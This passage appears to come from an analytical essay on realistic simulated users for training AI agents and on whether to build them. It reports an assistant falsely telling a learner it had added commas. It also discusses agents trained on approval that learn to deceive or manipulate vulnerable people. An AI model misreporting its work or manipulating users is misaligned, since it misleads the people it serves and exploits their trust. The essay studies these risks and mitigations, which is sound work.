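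Making simulated users more realistic can also remove a useful check on the agent. In one conversation that *MIMESIS* describes, an assistant wrongly told an English learner that it had added missing commas to some sentences. The real user thanked it, and so did MIMESIS, while Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, simulating the same user, all pointed out that the explanation didn't match the corrections. MIMESIS imitated the user better, but an agent trained for its approval would lose nothing by giving false explanations.

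An accurate simulator might even teach agents to manipulate people more effectively. People may see through tactics learned on a crude simulator, but an agent that practices on accurate reactions can learn when people stop objecting, which of them give in, and how much pressure makes them leave. Turing-RL's simulator also imitates particular people from their earlier messages, so an agent could in principle practice on a simulation of the person it is about to talk to. None of these projects tested whether agents learn more effective manipulation this way. The closest evidence is that what agents learned from Han and colleagues' predictor of heart reactions carried over to real users.

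More realism can't solve this, because the simulator in this case already models people accurately, and the fault lies in rewarding their approval. The reward has to change, for instance by checking whether the user was better off or by penalizing deception, as Wei and colleagues did. The training data can also be filtered, though Williams and colleagues found weaknesses in that approach.

### Whether to build them

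The developers of these simulators recognize that others could misuse them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues warn that a model trained to be indistinguishable from a particular person is well suited to impersonation and fraud. Zhu and colleagues warn that people could use realistic simulators to train systems that manipulate vulnerable people or maximize engagement at the expense of users' wellbeing.

Both teams still think the work is worthwhile. Wang, Zhang and colleagues judge that its benefits for research and applications outweigh the risks, and recommend watermarks and better detectors of AI-written text. These would help against impersonation, where the simulator's messages reach a victim, but would do little against someone who privately uses the simulator to train a manipulative agent, because the victim then sees only the agent's messages.

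The stronger argument is that without good simulators, developers would still have to find out how an agent treats a person in distress, and they would test it on people or on a prompted model that is too agreeable to reveal the problem. Zhu and colleagues found faults in about 3% of chatbots' messages to real users and to the simulators the team had fine-tuned, but in only 1% to 2.5% of messages to prompted models. Companies with many users can already train on real people's feedback, as Meta and OpenAI have done, so their agents could learn manipulation even without simulators. Withholding simulators would matter more for smaller groups that have no users of their own.

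A realistic simulation of a vulnerable user is dangerous as a source of reward in training, but valuable for testing an agent that has never trained on it. Outsiders can run such a test only if they have the simulator, and the most realistic simulators are built from the most private data. Zhu and colleagues say they cannot share the conversations used to build theirs, which protects the users of Ash but makes the simulator hard for anyone else to check.
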